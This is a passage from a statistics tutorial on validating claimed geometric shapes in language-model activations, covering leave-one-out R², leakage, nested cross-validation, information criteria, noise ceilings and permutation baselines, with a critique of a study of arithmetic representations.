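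When Simmons pooled the errors from all folds before dividing, the lowest score rose from −0.88 to −0.15 and the median from −0.128 to −0.031. With three folds instead of ten, the worst laboratory's score became 0.027, even though each model had less training data. The prediction errors gave little sign of overfitting, since the mean squared error was slightly smaller on new data than on the training data in 13 of the 15 laboratories. Simmons also found that a widely used R package reports the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes, which can never be negative and is 1 even when the two are perfectly negatively correlated.

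Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, compared these definitions in simulations with 20 to 100 observations. Pooling the errors gave an unbiased estimate. Averaging $R^2$ over folds, with each fold's own variance in the denominator, gave estimates that were far too low in small samples and still somewhat low at 100 observations. This version is undefined with one point per fold, because the point equals its own mean and the denominator is zero.

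A separate R² is also uninformative when a held-out group is large but uniform. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places and held out one continent at a time. It calculated R² from the pooled errors of all five continents, because places within one continent vary too little for a separate R² to be informative. It reported the median error in degrees for individual continents.

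### Leave-one-out from a single fit

For least squares, we can compute the results of leaving out each concept value in turn from a single fit to all n points. In this fit, ŷᵢ is the fitted value at point i, and the leverage hᵢᵢ is the amount by which ŷᵢ changes when yᵢ increases by 1.

Replace yᵢ with the leave-one-out prediction ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ and fit all n points again. The replaced point lies exactly on the curve fitted to the others, so it adds no error and the curve does not move. Restoring the true yᵢ then moves the fitted value by hᵢᵢ times the change:

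$$\hat y_i = \hat y_{(-i)} + h_{ii}\,(y_i - \hat y_{(-i)})$$

Subtracting both sides from yᵢ and rearranging gives

$$y_i - \hat y_{(-i)} = \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1-h_{ii}}$$

The leverages always add up to p, the number of coefficients. On an evenly spaced circle, every point has the same position relative to the others, so each leverage is p/n. For weekdays this is 3/7, which makes each leave-one-out error 7/4 of the in-sample error. The mean is a fit with one coefficient, so its leave-one-out errors are 7/6 of the in-sample deviations. Squaring these factors and dividing one by the other gives, for any n and p,

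$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\left(\frac{n-1}{n-p}\right)^2$$

The leverages depend only on the basis functions, so the formula holds both for a single dimension and for the R² pooled over 4,096 dimensions. When the activations are unrelated to the concepts, substituting the chance level k/(n − 1) into the formula gives an average held-out R² of −k/(n − p).

| Fit | n | p | In-sample R² at chance | Held-out R² at chance | In-sample R² at which held-out R² is 0 | Held-out R² when in-sample R² is 0.60 |
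|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, circle | 7 | 3 | 0.33 | −0.50 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Weekdays, sines and cosines of θ and 2θ | 7 | 5 | 0.67 | −2.00 | 0.89 | −2.60 |
| Months, circle | 12 | 3 | 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Hours of the day, circle | 24 | 3 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

In these designs, the held-out R² is a fixed function of the in-sample R², so leave-one-out adds no evidence about whether the fit arose by chance. But it puts the result on a more useful scale, where zero means the circle predicts a held-out day no better than the mean of the other six.

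A positive held-out R² is weak evidence by itself. On a single dimension of noise, 20% of weekday circles have an in-sample R² above 0.56 and therefore a positive held-out R². The top 5% have a held-out R² above 0.50.

A negative value is also only weak evidence against a circle. If the rest of the variance is independent noise, comparing the expected squared errors shows that a real weekday circle must explain at least 30% of the variance before it predicts better than the mean, because six noisy points are too few to estimate it well. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* found the same pattern in brain data. In small samples, in-sample effects were largest, but effects on test data were mostly negative. An effect that explained 2.4% of the variance began to generalise at about 100 people, and one that explained 0.5% needed 400.

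The formula uses the mean of the remaining days, the training mean, as its reference. If it used the mean of all seven days instead, a fit with an in-sample R² of 0.60 would have a held-out R² of −0.225. Predicting the training mean, with no fitted shape, would score −0.36, because the training mean always shifts away from the held-out point. For example, leaving out a high value lowers the mean of the remaining values.

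Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this shift also harms classifiers. They trained a regularised logistic regression on random labels, for which guessing gives an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, the average AUC was 0.23. They correct this by also removing a training example with the opposite label to the held-out one, which keeps the balance of labels constant. This raised the median AUC on 49 public datasets from 0.74 to 0.81. But it would leave only five days for training a probe that separates working days from weekends.

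### Why a missing point between neighbours is easy to predict

If activations vary smoothly with the concept value, the average of a point's two neighbours predicts the point well, whatever the overall shape. Computing this average requires knowing only which points are adjacent, yet on a perfect circle it gives a held-out R² of 0.90 for seven days and 0.98 for twelve months.

Even a random walk, which follows no fixed shape, gets a high held-out R² when each held-out point is predicted by the average of its two neighbours. In a walk of 100 points, the variance of the prediction error is half the variance of a single step, while the variance of the points around their overall mean is about 17 times that of a step. The held-out R² is therefore about 0.97. It is still about 0.88 if the researcher holds out ten points in a row and predicts them with a straight line across the gap. A helix fitted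 to the numbers 0 to 99 should therefore be required to predict held-out numbers better than straight lines between the remaining ones do.

Probes can exploit similarity between neighbours too. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) considers a model that represents only which country a place is in. A probe trained on coordinates could learn each country's position from the training labels and put a held-out French city roughly in the right place, so the map would come from the labels rather than the model. To test for this, the paper held out whole countries, states and decades.

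| What the researcher leaves out | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One concept value at a time | Very small sets, such as days or months | A smooth curve of almost any shape can predict the missing point |
| Random folds, repeated with new splits | Dozens of values or more, especially without a natural order | In ordered sets, most held-out values still have a near neighbour in training |
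| A block of neighbours | Ordered sets, when the claim is about the overall shape | Small sets leave too few points for a stable fit |
| A whole range, such as 80 to 99 | A claim that the pattern continues beyond the training values | A correct shape can fail because of small errors in its coefficients |

For weekdays, holding out a block of adjacent days makes the held-out predictions much worse. On pure noise, the expected squared errors correspond to a held-out R² of −0.50 when one day is missing, −1.1 when two adjacent days are missing, and −3.2 when three are. For numbers, the effect of holding out a block depends on the period. A sine of period 10 completes eight cycles between 0 and 79, so its continuation to 99 is well determined. A sine of period 100 completes less than one cycle over the same range, so its continuation is less well determined.

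These splits test predictions only at concept values that exist, so they don't test the arcs in between, which Gupta and colleagues point out come from interpolation.

### Leaks

A leak occurs when held-out points influence any step before the test. According to the University of Edinburgh's machine-learning lecture notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, test data must not be used in any procedure that makes a choice about the model. Activation studies most often break this rule when centring the data, running PCA, or choosing the layer or period.

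Subtracting the mean of all seven days before running leave-one-out inflates the held-out R². If a circle is then fitted without an intercept, each leverage is 2/7 instead of 3/7, and an in-sample R² of 0.60 gives a held-out R² of 0.22 instead of 0.10. With 100 evenly spaced points, the same mistake would change the held-out R² by only 0.0002.

Fitting PCA to all the points is a subtler leak. PCA does not use the concept values, so the chance level of an encoding fit stays at −0.50 if the researcher fixes the number of components in advance. But the held-out day still influences the components used to predict it. The researcher can avoid this by fitting PCA to the training days alone and scoring each prediction against the full activation. Scoring only within the retained components would ignore any part of the held-out day that lies outside them. Keeping components 2 and 3 because they show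 a circle is a more serious mistake, since that choice uses the concept values.

Choosing the period can inflate held-out R² much more. If the researcher uses all seven days to pick the best of the three weekday circles (with angle θ, 2θ or 3θ) on a single dimension of noise, and then runs leave-one-out, the average held-out R² is 0.125, compared with −0.50 for a circle chosen in advance. Picking the best of 32 layers has the same kind of effect, though layers resemble one another and so count as fewer than 32 independent attempts.

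Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared the size of such leaks on 2,047 datasets. Fitting a scaler or PCA to all the data changed AUC by at most 0.005. Picking the best of several models by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and picking the best random seed raised it by 0.045. The ranking probably carries over to activation studies, but preprocessing may have a larger effect there. Roth's datasets had at least 100 rows, with a median of about 1,900. He says the bias from preprocessing is proportional to the ratio of features to rows, which is rarely small with seven rows.

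### Nested cross-validation

*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Mervyn Stone with separating two uses of cross-validation, choosing a model and assessing it. A score that has picked the best circle is no longer a fair assessment of that circle. Nested cross-validation uses an inner loop to choose and an outer loop to assess. Suppose the researcher wants to choose among 32 layers and three periods for the weekdays:

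1. Set aside one day, including every template that contains it.
2. For each of the 96 combinations of layer and period, run leave-one-out on the remaining six days. Each fit uses five days and predicts the sixth, with centring and any PCA recalculated on those five.
3. Choose the combination with the highest held-out R² in this inner loop. Raw errors would not be comparable, because activations differ in size between layers.
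4. Refit the chosen combination to all six days, again recalculating every preprocessing step.
5. Predict the day set aside in step 1. Divide its squared error, and the squared error of the six-day mean, by the variance of the six training days at the chosen layer.
6. Repeat for the other six days, add up the two kinds of scaled error separately, and calculate one R² from the totals.

This takes 7 × (6 × 96 + 1) = 4,039 fits, which run quickly because the regressions are so small. The score measures the whole procedure, including the search. If different outer rounds choose different layers or periods, the researcher should report the disagreement, because it means the data do not identify a single circle.

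*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* tested validation methods on pure noise. Nested cross-validation scored at chance for every sample size, while methods that pooled training and test data during selection scored above chance.

Nested cross-validation accounts only for choices made inside the loop. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* notes that in a small dataset the researcher has already seen every subject and may have adjusted the method accordingly. Someone who looked at a plot of all seven days before deciding to fit a circle has used all seven to choose the model, even if the code later holds some of them out. The paper recommends isolating the test data from the beginning or preregistering a replication.

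### How uncertain the result is

Cross-validation scores from small datasets have wide error bars. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, used simulations and brain-imaging results to estimate these error bars for binary classifiers. The measured accuracy could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction with 30 samples, 10 with 100, and 3 with 1,000. The error would fall outside these ranges for one dataset in ten, and correlated samples would widen them.

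The spread between folds understates the uncertainty in a cross-validated error estimate, because the folds share most of their training data. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated a classifier with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. In Roth's collection, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value in only 55% of cases.

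Bates and colleagues also show that cross-validation gives little information about the particular fit a researcher reports. For least squares with normal noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent of that fit's true error once the inputs are fixed. The estimate measures the method's average performance over many possible training sets. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an example with tumour samples from 295 patients. Researchers trained a classifier on each of 10,000 draws of 50 patients and found almost no relation between its leave-one-out error and its error on the other patients.

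More splits help up to a point. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, write the variance of an average over K random splits as

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

where σ² is the variance of a single split's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits. Extra splits shrink the first term but leave τ, which comes from having only one finite dataset. In their simulations with 5 to 100 labelled examples, going from 5 splits to 20 made the estimate more precise by an amount equivalent to multiplying the test data by 1.1 to 2.0.

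Baygin and colleagues warn that leave-one-out estimates can have high variance. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) prove that under reasonable conditions leave-one-out has the smallest total variance of any k-fold scheme, counting both the variance from sampling the data and the variance from splitting them at random. Both claims can hold, because the smallest variance may still be large. With seven days of data, there is only one way to make the leave-one-out split, so repeating it changes nothing and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the data.

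The size of that uncertainty depends on the effective number of dimensions. For weekday circles fitted to noise, the held-out R² has a standard deviation of 0.53 if one direction dominates the activations, and about 0.01 if the variance is spread equally over 4,096 directions.

Being free to choose among analysis methods adds to the uncertainty. Varoquaux took brain scans of people viewing faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should have scored above 50%. He ran nearly 50 standard analysis pipelines on the data. Their scores ranged from 44% to 52% with 12 sessions, but some reached 71% with four.

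### When there is too little to hold out

The best remedy is to add concept values. For a circle, the chance level of the held-out R² rises to −0.10 with 23 evenly spaced values, so the 24 hours of the day are a much better test than the seven days of the week. The new values must have distinct positions on the proposed shape. "Monday morning" and "Monday evening", for example, have the same position on the weekday circle.

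Researchers can't sample more days of the week, but they can test the method on another set of concepts. They might use the weekdays to choose the layer, the preprocessing and the rule that one cycle of the concept makes one turn of the circle, then apply those same choices once to the months. Success would support a general claim that the model represents calendar cycles as circles, though two sets are still a small sample. For comparing analysis methods, Varoquaux similarly recommends testing across several datasets, which he considers the only sound option at typical sample sizes.

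If neither is possible, the claim should be weaker. Seven points can be joined in a closed loop in 360 ways, ignoring direction and starting point. If the researcher planned the test in advance and the shortest loop through the weekday averages visits the days in calendar order, a random assignment of days to averages would give the same result one time in 360. This supports a claim about the order of the days, whether or not the points lie on a circle.

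## Comparing models of different complexity

A researcher who has fitted a circle to the months can always raise R² by adding the second harmonic, the sine and cosine of 2θ. Several standard criteria correct for the extra coefficients, but with only 12 months they can lead to different choices of model.

Suppose a circle (p = 3 coefficients) explains 62% of the variance among 12 monthly averages along one activation dimension, and a circle plus second harmonic (p = 5) explains 75%.

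### Adjusted R² and the Olkin-Pratt estimator

Adjusted R² divides the squared error and the total squared deviation by their degrees of freedom before comparing them:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p}$$

This gives 0.54 for the circle and 0.61 for the larger model. Adjusted R² estimates the share of variance that a model would explain if its best coefficients were known exactly, so it does not include the error added by estimating them. Adding functions raises it whenever their F value is above 1. With 12 months, adding two useless functions raises it 41% of the time. A single value may also be far from the true value. On one dimension of pure noise, 5% of weekday circles have an adjusted R² above 0.66.

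Adjusted R² is also slightly biased when the true R² is above zero, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Karch (2020), in *Improving on Adjusted R-Squared*, found that it was up to 0.05 too low with 10 observations and five predictors. The Olkin-Pratt estimator, published in 1958, removes this bias:

$$\hat\rho^2 = 1-\frac{n-3}{n-p}\,(1-R^2)\left[1+\frac{z}{c}+\frac{2z^2}{c(c+1)}+\frac{6z^3}{c(c+1)(c+2)}+\dots\right]$$

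with z = 1 − R² and c = (n − p + 2)/2. Researchers had avoided it because of the infinite series, but Karch found a way to compute it exactly within milliseconds. For the months it gives 0.59 and 0.66.

Of the 20 estimators that Karch simulated, only the Olkin-Pratt estimator showed no bias in any setting. However, adjusted R² with negative values set to zero had the smallest mean squared error overall. The Olkin-Pratt estimator is not exactly unbiased here, because it assumes normally distributed random predictors and the sines and cosines of the months are fixed.

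### The F test and held-out error

The F test asks whether the extra functions explain more than useless ones would. It applies only to nested models, where the larger model contains the smaller:

$$F=\frac{(R_2^2-R_1^2)/(p_2-p_1)}{(1-R_2^2)/(n-p_2)}=\frac{0.13/2}{0.25/7}=1.8$$

With 2 and 7 degrees of freedom, useless added functions would produce an F statistic at least this large 23% of the time. This result is weak evidence for the plain circle, because the larger model would have needed an R² of 0.84 to reach significance at the 5% level.

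The leave-one-out formula gives a held-out R² of 0.43 for the circle and 0.38 for the larger model. Held-out error includes the error added by estimating the coefficients, which adjusted R² leaves out. Even if a second harmonic exists, fitting it may make predictions worse, because 11 months are too few to estimate it well.

### AIC, AICc and BIC

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how far the fitted model's probability distribution is from the process that generated the data. AICc adds a correction for small samples. For a regression with normal errors of unknown variance, Robert Maier (2013), in *Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models*, gives

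$$\mathrm{AIC}=n\ln\frac{SSE}{n}+2(p+1),\qquad \mathrm{AICc}=n\ln\frac{SSE}{n}+\frac{2(p+1)\,n}{n-p-2}$$

Lower AIC and AICc values are better, and only differences between models matter. The larger model's AIC is lower by 1.0, but the circle's AICc is lower by 10.1. Maier notes that researchers usually treat a difference below 2 as weak evidence and one above 5 as strong.

The correction is large because the researcher must also estimate the error variance. A curve with many coefficients fits some of the noise, so SSE/n underestimates that variance and the model's predictions appear more precise than they are. New measurements then have very low probability under the model. With 12 months of data, the AICc penalty is 13.7 for three coefficients and 28.8 for five, compared with 8 and 12 for AIC.

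The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the AIC penalty with (p + 1) ln n. The larger model's BIC is lower by only 0.05, effectively a tie. BIC approximates −2 times the log marginal likelihood in large samples by dropping terms that do not grow with n, but at n = 12 those terms can be as large as the ones it keeps.

Although these criteria estimate different quantities, each of their verdicts depends only on n, the two coefficient counts and the ratio of the squared errors, here 0.38/0.25 = 1.52. They can therefore be compared by the R² that the larger model would need to be chosen over a circle with 0.62:

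| Criterion | Circle | With second harmonic | Favours | R² the larger model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | 0.54 | 0.61 | larger model | 0.70 |
| Olkin-Pratt | 0.59 | 0.66 | larger model | 0.70 |
| AIC | −3.6 | −4.6 | larger model, weakly | 0.73 |
| BIC | −1.67 | −1.73 | neither | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out R² | 0.43 | 0.38 | circle | 0.77 |
| F test at 5% | | F = 1.8 | circle by default | 0.84 |
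| AICc | 2.1 | 12.2 | circle, strongly | 0.89 |

The observed value of 0.75 is in the middle of this range. With 1,200 evenly spaced concept values, every criterion would favour the larger model.

Some of the criteria fail with seven weekdays. AICc divides by n − p − 2, which is zero for a circle plus a second harmonic, so it is undefined for that model. AIC and BIC always select the model with three harmonics, because it fits seven points exactly and the logarithm of a zero error is minus infinity.

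AICc also assumes that the model is correct apart from noise. Maier shows that if it is not, AICc can shift by an unknown amount. However, *A corrected AIC for the selection of seemingly unrelated regressions models* (2009), which covers several outputs at once, reports a small-sample simulation in which the corrected criterion selected better models than its competitors. Allowing for correlated outputs requires an error covariance matrix, though. A circle through 12 months leaves nine residual degrees of freedom, so this matrix can cover at most nine activation dimensions.

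### Marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, averages the probability of the data over all parameter values, weighted by a prior distribution chosen before the fit. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) writes the marginal likelihood as the likelihood of the best fit times an Occam factor between 0 and 1. The factor is small when the prior spreads over many curves that fit the data badly. Researchers usually report the difference between two log marginal likelihoods in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A difference of five nats means the data are about 150 times as probable under one model as under the other.

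This method can compare models that are not nested. It also handles redundant parameters well. AIC and BIC penalise every parameter, while the evidence penalises only those that the data constrain, as *The Nanohertz Gravitational Wave Astronomer* (2021) explains. A sine that is zero at every whole number would therefore add no penalty.

The main weakness is the prior. In an example from *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017), raising a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 divides the marginal likelihood by about 10 but hardly changes the fitted parameter. The effect can decide a comparison. For a regression with known error variance σ², a formula in Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, implies

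$$\ln Z_2-\ln Z_1=\frac{g}{1+g}\cdot\frac{SSE_1-SSE_2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{p_2-p_1}{2}\ln(1+g)$$

where g is the prior variance of the coefficients divided by their sampling variance. In the month example, take σ² to be the larger model's squared error divided by its 7 degrees of freedom. The larger model then wins by 0.2 nats at g = 1, while the circle wins by 5.1 nats at g = 1,000. The data are the same in both cases.

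Even with a reasonable prior, the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the model before fitting. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that this differs from how well the fitted model predicts new data.

Marginal likelihoods also tend to exaggerate certainty. Oelrich and colleagues re-examined a comparison of nine macroeconomic models in which one had a probability of 0.99. When they resampled the data 1,000 times, some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, and five different models did so at least once. For linear regression, they proved that the log evidence ratio varies most between samples when the models make very different predictions, when they share few of their degrees of freedom, and when they understate the noise. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), a study of evolutionary trees, found that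 Bayesian model selection can strongly favor one of several models that are almost equally wrong.

### Choosing the rivals

None of these criteria can show that a better model is missing from the comparison. Twelve points evenly spaced along a straight line have no circular structure, but a circle explains 63% of their variance, and adding a second harmonic raises this to 79%. The same two fits explain 62% and 75% of the variance in the invented months, so that data could come from a linear trend from January to December plus noise. A line would also be a simpler model, since it has one basis function, fewer than either closed curve.

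A circular fit needs to be compared with at least one other model that has the same number of basis functions. For months, a parabola in the month number is a good choice because it has k = 2 and bends smoothly without closing. It explains 78% of the variance of a perfect twelve-month circle, so an R² of 0.78 for a circle is unimpressive if a parabola fits the data equally well. A helix with many basis functions could be compared with a polynomial or spline that has the same number. For both models, any period, degree or knots must be chosen inside the cross-validation loop.

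PCA with k components gives the upper limit on the variance that any curve lying in a k-dimensional subspace can explain. Suppose a parabola, used as a generic curve, explains 55% of the variance, a circle 80% and two principal components 85%. The circle then covers 25 of the 30 percentage points between the parabola and the best possible plane. If the parabola had explained 78%, there would be little reason to call the shape a circle.

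Researchers sometimes also want to credit part of the R² to each basis function. For evenly spaced months, the harmonics are uncorrelated and their shares add up to the total R². But on the numbers 0 to 99, a straight line explains 61% of the variance of a sine with period 100, so the two overlap. *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram* (Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen, 2025) shows that the overlap can even be negative. In its example, one predictor explains half the variance and another explains none, but together they explain all of it. Adding a predictor can also lower the held-out R², which would make its share negative. It is safer to compare complete models with and without the basis function.

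### Noise ceilings

Even the correct shape may not reach an R² of 1, because the concept averages contain sampling error. A language model produces the same activation for the same prompt every time, so this error comes from the choice of prompts. A different set of 20 templates would give slightly different monthly averages. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could achieve given this error, and the explainable variance is the total variance minus the variance due to this error.

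Neuroscientists have the same problem with repeated recordings. Cumming and Haefner (2008), in *An improved estimator of Variance Explained in the presence of noise*, subtract the expected noise from both the squared error and the total, and allow for the fitted coefficients. If s² is the squared standard error of each average, and s² is well estimated, their formula becomes

$$\hat\nu=1-\frac{SSE-(n-p)\,s^2}{SST-(n-1)\,s^2}$$

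If s² is 2% of the total squared deviation in the month example, noise accounts for 11 × 2% = 22% of the total, which leaves 78% explainable. The circle explains 1 − (0.38 − 0.18)/0.78, or 74%, of the explainable variance, and the larger model explains 86%.

Maier argues that AICc is the wrong criterion when measurements come with error bars, and that AIC should be used in the form SSE/s² + 2p. AICc strongly favors the circle, but this form of AIC modestly favors the larger model with the second harmonic, which scores 22.5 against 25 for the circle.

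Cumming and Haefner applied their estimator to 109 neurons in the visual cortex of two macaque monkeys. They fitted each neuron's responses with a six-parameter Gabor function, which is a wave multiplied by a bell curve. The correction raised the average explained variance from 82% to 98%, but a statistical test rejected the Gabor function for 22 neurons. One of these had an uncorrected explained variance of 94%, but its responses had too little noise to account for the remaining 6%.

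In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) compared this estimator with later ones, including their own. In simulations with 362 stimuli and four repeats, their estimator was the most accurate, and the 2008 estimator was nearly as accurate. A popular correction based on correlating two halves of the data averaged 1.04 when the true value was 0.5. They also added confidence intervals, which for many real neurons covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Confidence intervals are at least as necessary for estimates based on seven or twelve concepts.

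The noise estimate can be too high or too low. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that noise shared between repeats inflates the ceiling, while real differences in the response between repeats cause common estimators to underestimate it. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected score to the corrected score, capped at 1.

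If every month appears in the same 20 sentence templates, a template that shifts all months equally doesn't change the differences between them, but it does increase the scatter within each month. This makes s² too large and the corrected R² too high. Subtracting each template's mean before estimating s² prevents this.

### Counting the same evidence many times

Likelihood-based criteria add up evidence over data points and dimensions, so they overstate the evidence when these are not independent. Suppose a researcher copies the single output in the month example 100 times and treats the copies as separate dimensions. R², adjusted R² and leave-one-out R² do not change, but the AIC difference in favour of the larger model grows from 1 to 102, and the AICc difference in favour of the circle grows from 10 to 1,006. The F value is still 1.8, but it now appears to have 200 and 700 degrees of freedom,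 for which the 5% threshold is only about 1.2. The same thing happens with real activation dimensions to the extent that they are correlated.

Repeated prompts have a similar effect. Suppose each month has 20 prompts and differences between months make up half of the total variance. The two models then explain 31% and 37.5% of the variance among the 240 activations. If the researcher sets n = 240, AICc favours the larger model by 20 and BIC by 13, although there are only 12 months. To compare shapes, the researcher should either fit the models to the concept averages or include a separate error term for each concept.

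### Ribbons and tori in arithmetic

This problem affects a large recent comparison of shapes. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied how three language models (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B) add and multiply numbers below 100. They recorded activations at the final equals sign of problems that the models answered correctly, and examined 108 concepts, such as the operands, their digits and the carries. Each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing method forms one "cell", for a total of 4,860. The analysis has four stages:

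1. **Decodability.** Average the activations for each concept value, and keep the directions along which the averages vary more than they do after shuffling the labels. Without preprocessing, 1,445 of 1,620 cells (89%) passed.
2. **Shape.** Fit six named shapes within these directions and compare the best one with a cubic polynomial. The shape must win by at least 5 nats, or 10 if six or fewer concept values remain.
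3. **Ownership.** Remove the directions of related concepts, which the researchers listed in advance, and fit the shape again. The concept "owns" the shape if its lead over the cubic grows. Otherwise the shape is "inherited".
4. **Causal use.** Replace the part of the activation along the shape's directions with its average. The cell passes if this changes the score of the correct answer by at least 0.5 logits more than, or less than, the same change along random directions.

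Of 1,457 cells with a shape fit, the evidence was highest for a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value, in 1,208 and for a torus, which combines circles of two different periods, in 230. In 338 cells, the best shape, always a ribbon or torus, also beat the runner-up by the threshold and passed further checks. Of the 1,330 cells with an ownership verdict, 253 (19%) owned their shape, and only 46 passed all four stages. Causal use was about equally common among owned shapes (41%) and inherited ones (42%).

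The likelihood in stage 2 counts problems, not concept values, as independent evidence. It models each activation as a point on the shape plus independent noise. The squared error for a shape f then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{\text{problems}}\lVert z-f(v)\rVert^2=\sum_{\text{problems}}\lVert z-\mu_v\rVert^2+\sum_v N_v\,\lVert\mu_v-f(v)\rVert^2$$

Here z is an activation, v its concept value, μᵥ the average activation for that value and Nᵥ the number of problems with that value. The first part is the same for every shape, so all the information about shape is in the second, which multiplies each average's distance from the curve by Nᵥ. Ten digits with 800 problems each therefore count as 8,000 observations of the shape.

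The effect is large even when there is no shape to find. Suppose the averages for ten digits lie in random order in nine dimensions, and their variance is a tenth of the scatter around them. A ribbon has five basis functions and explains 5/9 of the variance among the averages by chance, while a cubic has three and explains 3/9. Over 8,000 problems and nine dimensions, this difference gives the ribbon an advantage of 8,000 × 9 × 0.1 × (2/9) / 2 = 800 nats. The penalty for its extra coefficients is only on the order of 100 nats, so the ribbon would easily pass the 5-nat threshold.

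The ribbon and torus also have the most basis functions, five and four respectively, while no other candidate has more than three. Their success in every strongly supported comparison is therefore to be expected if the averages have any stable arrangement that the simpler shapes do not fit exactly. With six consecutive concept values, a ribbon has as many coefficients per dimension as there are values, so it fits any averages perfectly. Raising the threshold to 10 nats does little to offset this advantage when the gaps are thousands of nats.

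Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the gap depends on the number of problems and dimensions, and they compare gaps only within a cell. But they use the same 5-nat threshold for every cell. Among their twelve main concepts, the strongly supported shapes had a median lead of 10,866 nats over the cubic.

The top evidence grade has three further safeguards. First, the shape must keep the highest evidence under every combination of three random seeds and three prior variances, but all of these comparisons count problems in the same way. Second, its cross-validation error can be up to 10% higher than that of the best alternative. In the random-digit example, the ribbon and the cubic differ by only about 2%, because scatter within each digit dominates the error. Third, the shape is compared with 10,000 permutations of the values, but the paper does not specify how the values were permuted. The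 test would be strong if all problems with the same digit moved together, since random orders would then produce large gaps too. Shuffling the labels problem by problem would make the averages nearly coincide, and almost any decodable concept would pass.

The 19% figure also depends on a strict definition of ownership. A shape whose lead falls from 30,000 to 20,000 nats after the removal counts as inherited, even though most of the evidence for it remains. In one of the 46 cells that passed every stage (the sum of the tens digits at layer 20 of GPT-J), the lead rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats, although the removal took away 70% of the variance. A rise like this means that the removed part had been reducing the shape's lead over the cubic. The 19% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many shapes exist independently of related concepts.

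A modified model would count the evidence about shape correctly:

$$z=f(v)+u_v+\varepsilon,\qquad u_v\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2 I)$$

The new term uᵥ lets each concept average deviate from the curve by an amount shared by all problems with that value. Adding problems would then make the averages more precise, but would not provide thousands of independent tests of a ribbon, because there are still only ten digits.

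## Choosing a null baseline

The formulas for the chance level assume independent activations and an analysis fixed in advance. When either assumption fails, researchers can measure the chance level by running the same analysis on data or networks that lack the claimed structure. Each such null baseline removes some properties of the original and keeps others. If the original scores clearly higher than the baseline, the properties they share can't explain the difference, but any of the removed properties could.

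The table lists the main baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Null baseline | What it keeps | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The basis functions would fit any assignment of labels about as well |
| Random directions of equal rank | The number of directions | Any directions would have done as well |
| Arbitrary concept sets | The network, the prompts and the search | Any set of words gives this shape |
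| Control task for a probe | The probe, and one label per word | The probe memorised a label for each word |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the input text | The structure was already in the input |
| Partly trained networks | What the network learns early | The structure comes from simple early learning, such as word frequency |
| Surrogate data | Smoothness or covariance | Any smooth sequence, or any data with the same spectrum, would score as high |

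### The permutation test

For the weekday circle, a permutation test has five steps:

1. Run the full analysis with the correct labels and record the score, such as the circle's R².
2. Assign the seven labels to the seven days at random. All prompts that contain the same day must get the same label.
3. Rerun the full analysis, including every choice that used the labels the first time, and record the new score.
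4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Calculate the p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{null scores at least as high as the real one}\}}{B+1}$$

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the correct assignment is just one more random assignment, and its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the correct assignment itself. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that when software leaves it out, a test at the 5% level with 20 permutations gives false positives 9.5% of the time. In the paper's genetics example, 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them.

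Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If a researcher picks the best of the three weekday circles (with angle θ, 2θ or 3θ) and then keeps that circle fixed while shuffling the labels, the test gives p < 0.05 about three times as often as it should on a single dimension of noise. The researcher needs to pick the best of the three circles again for each shuffle.

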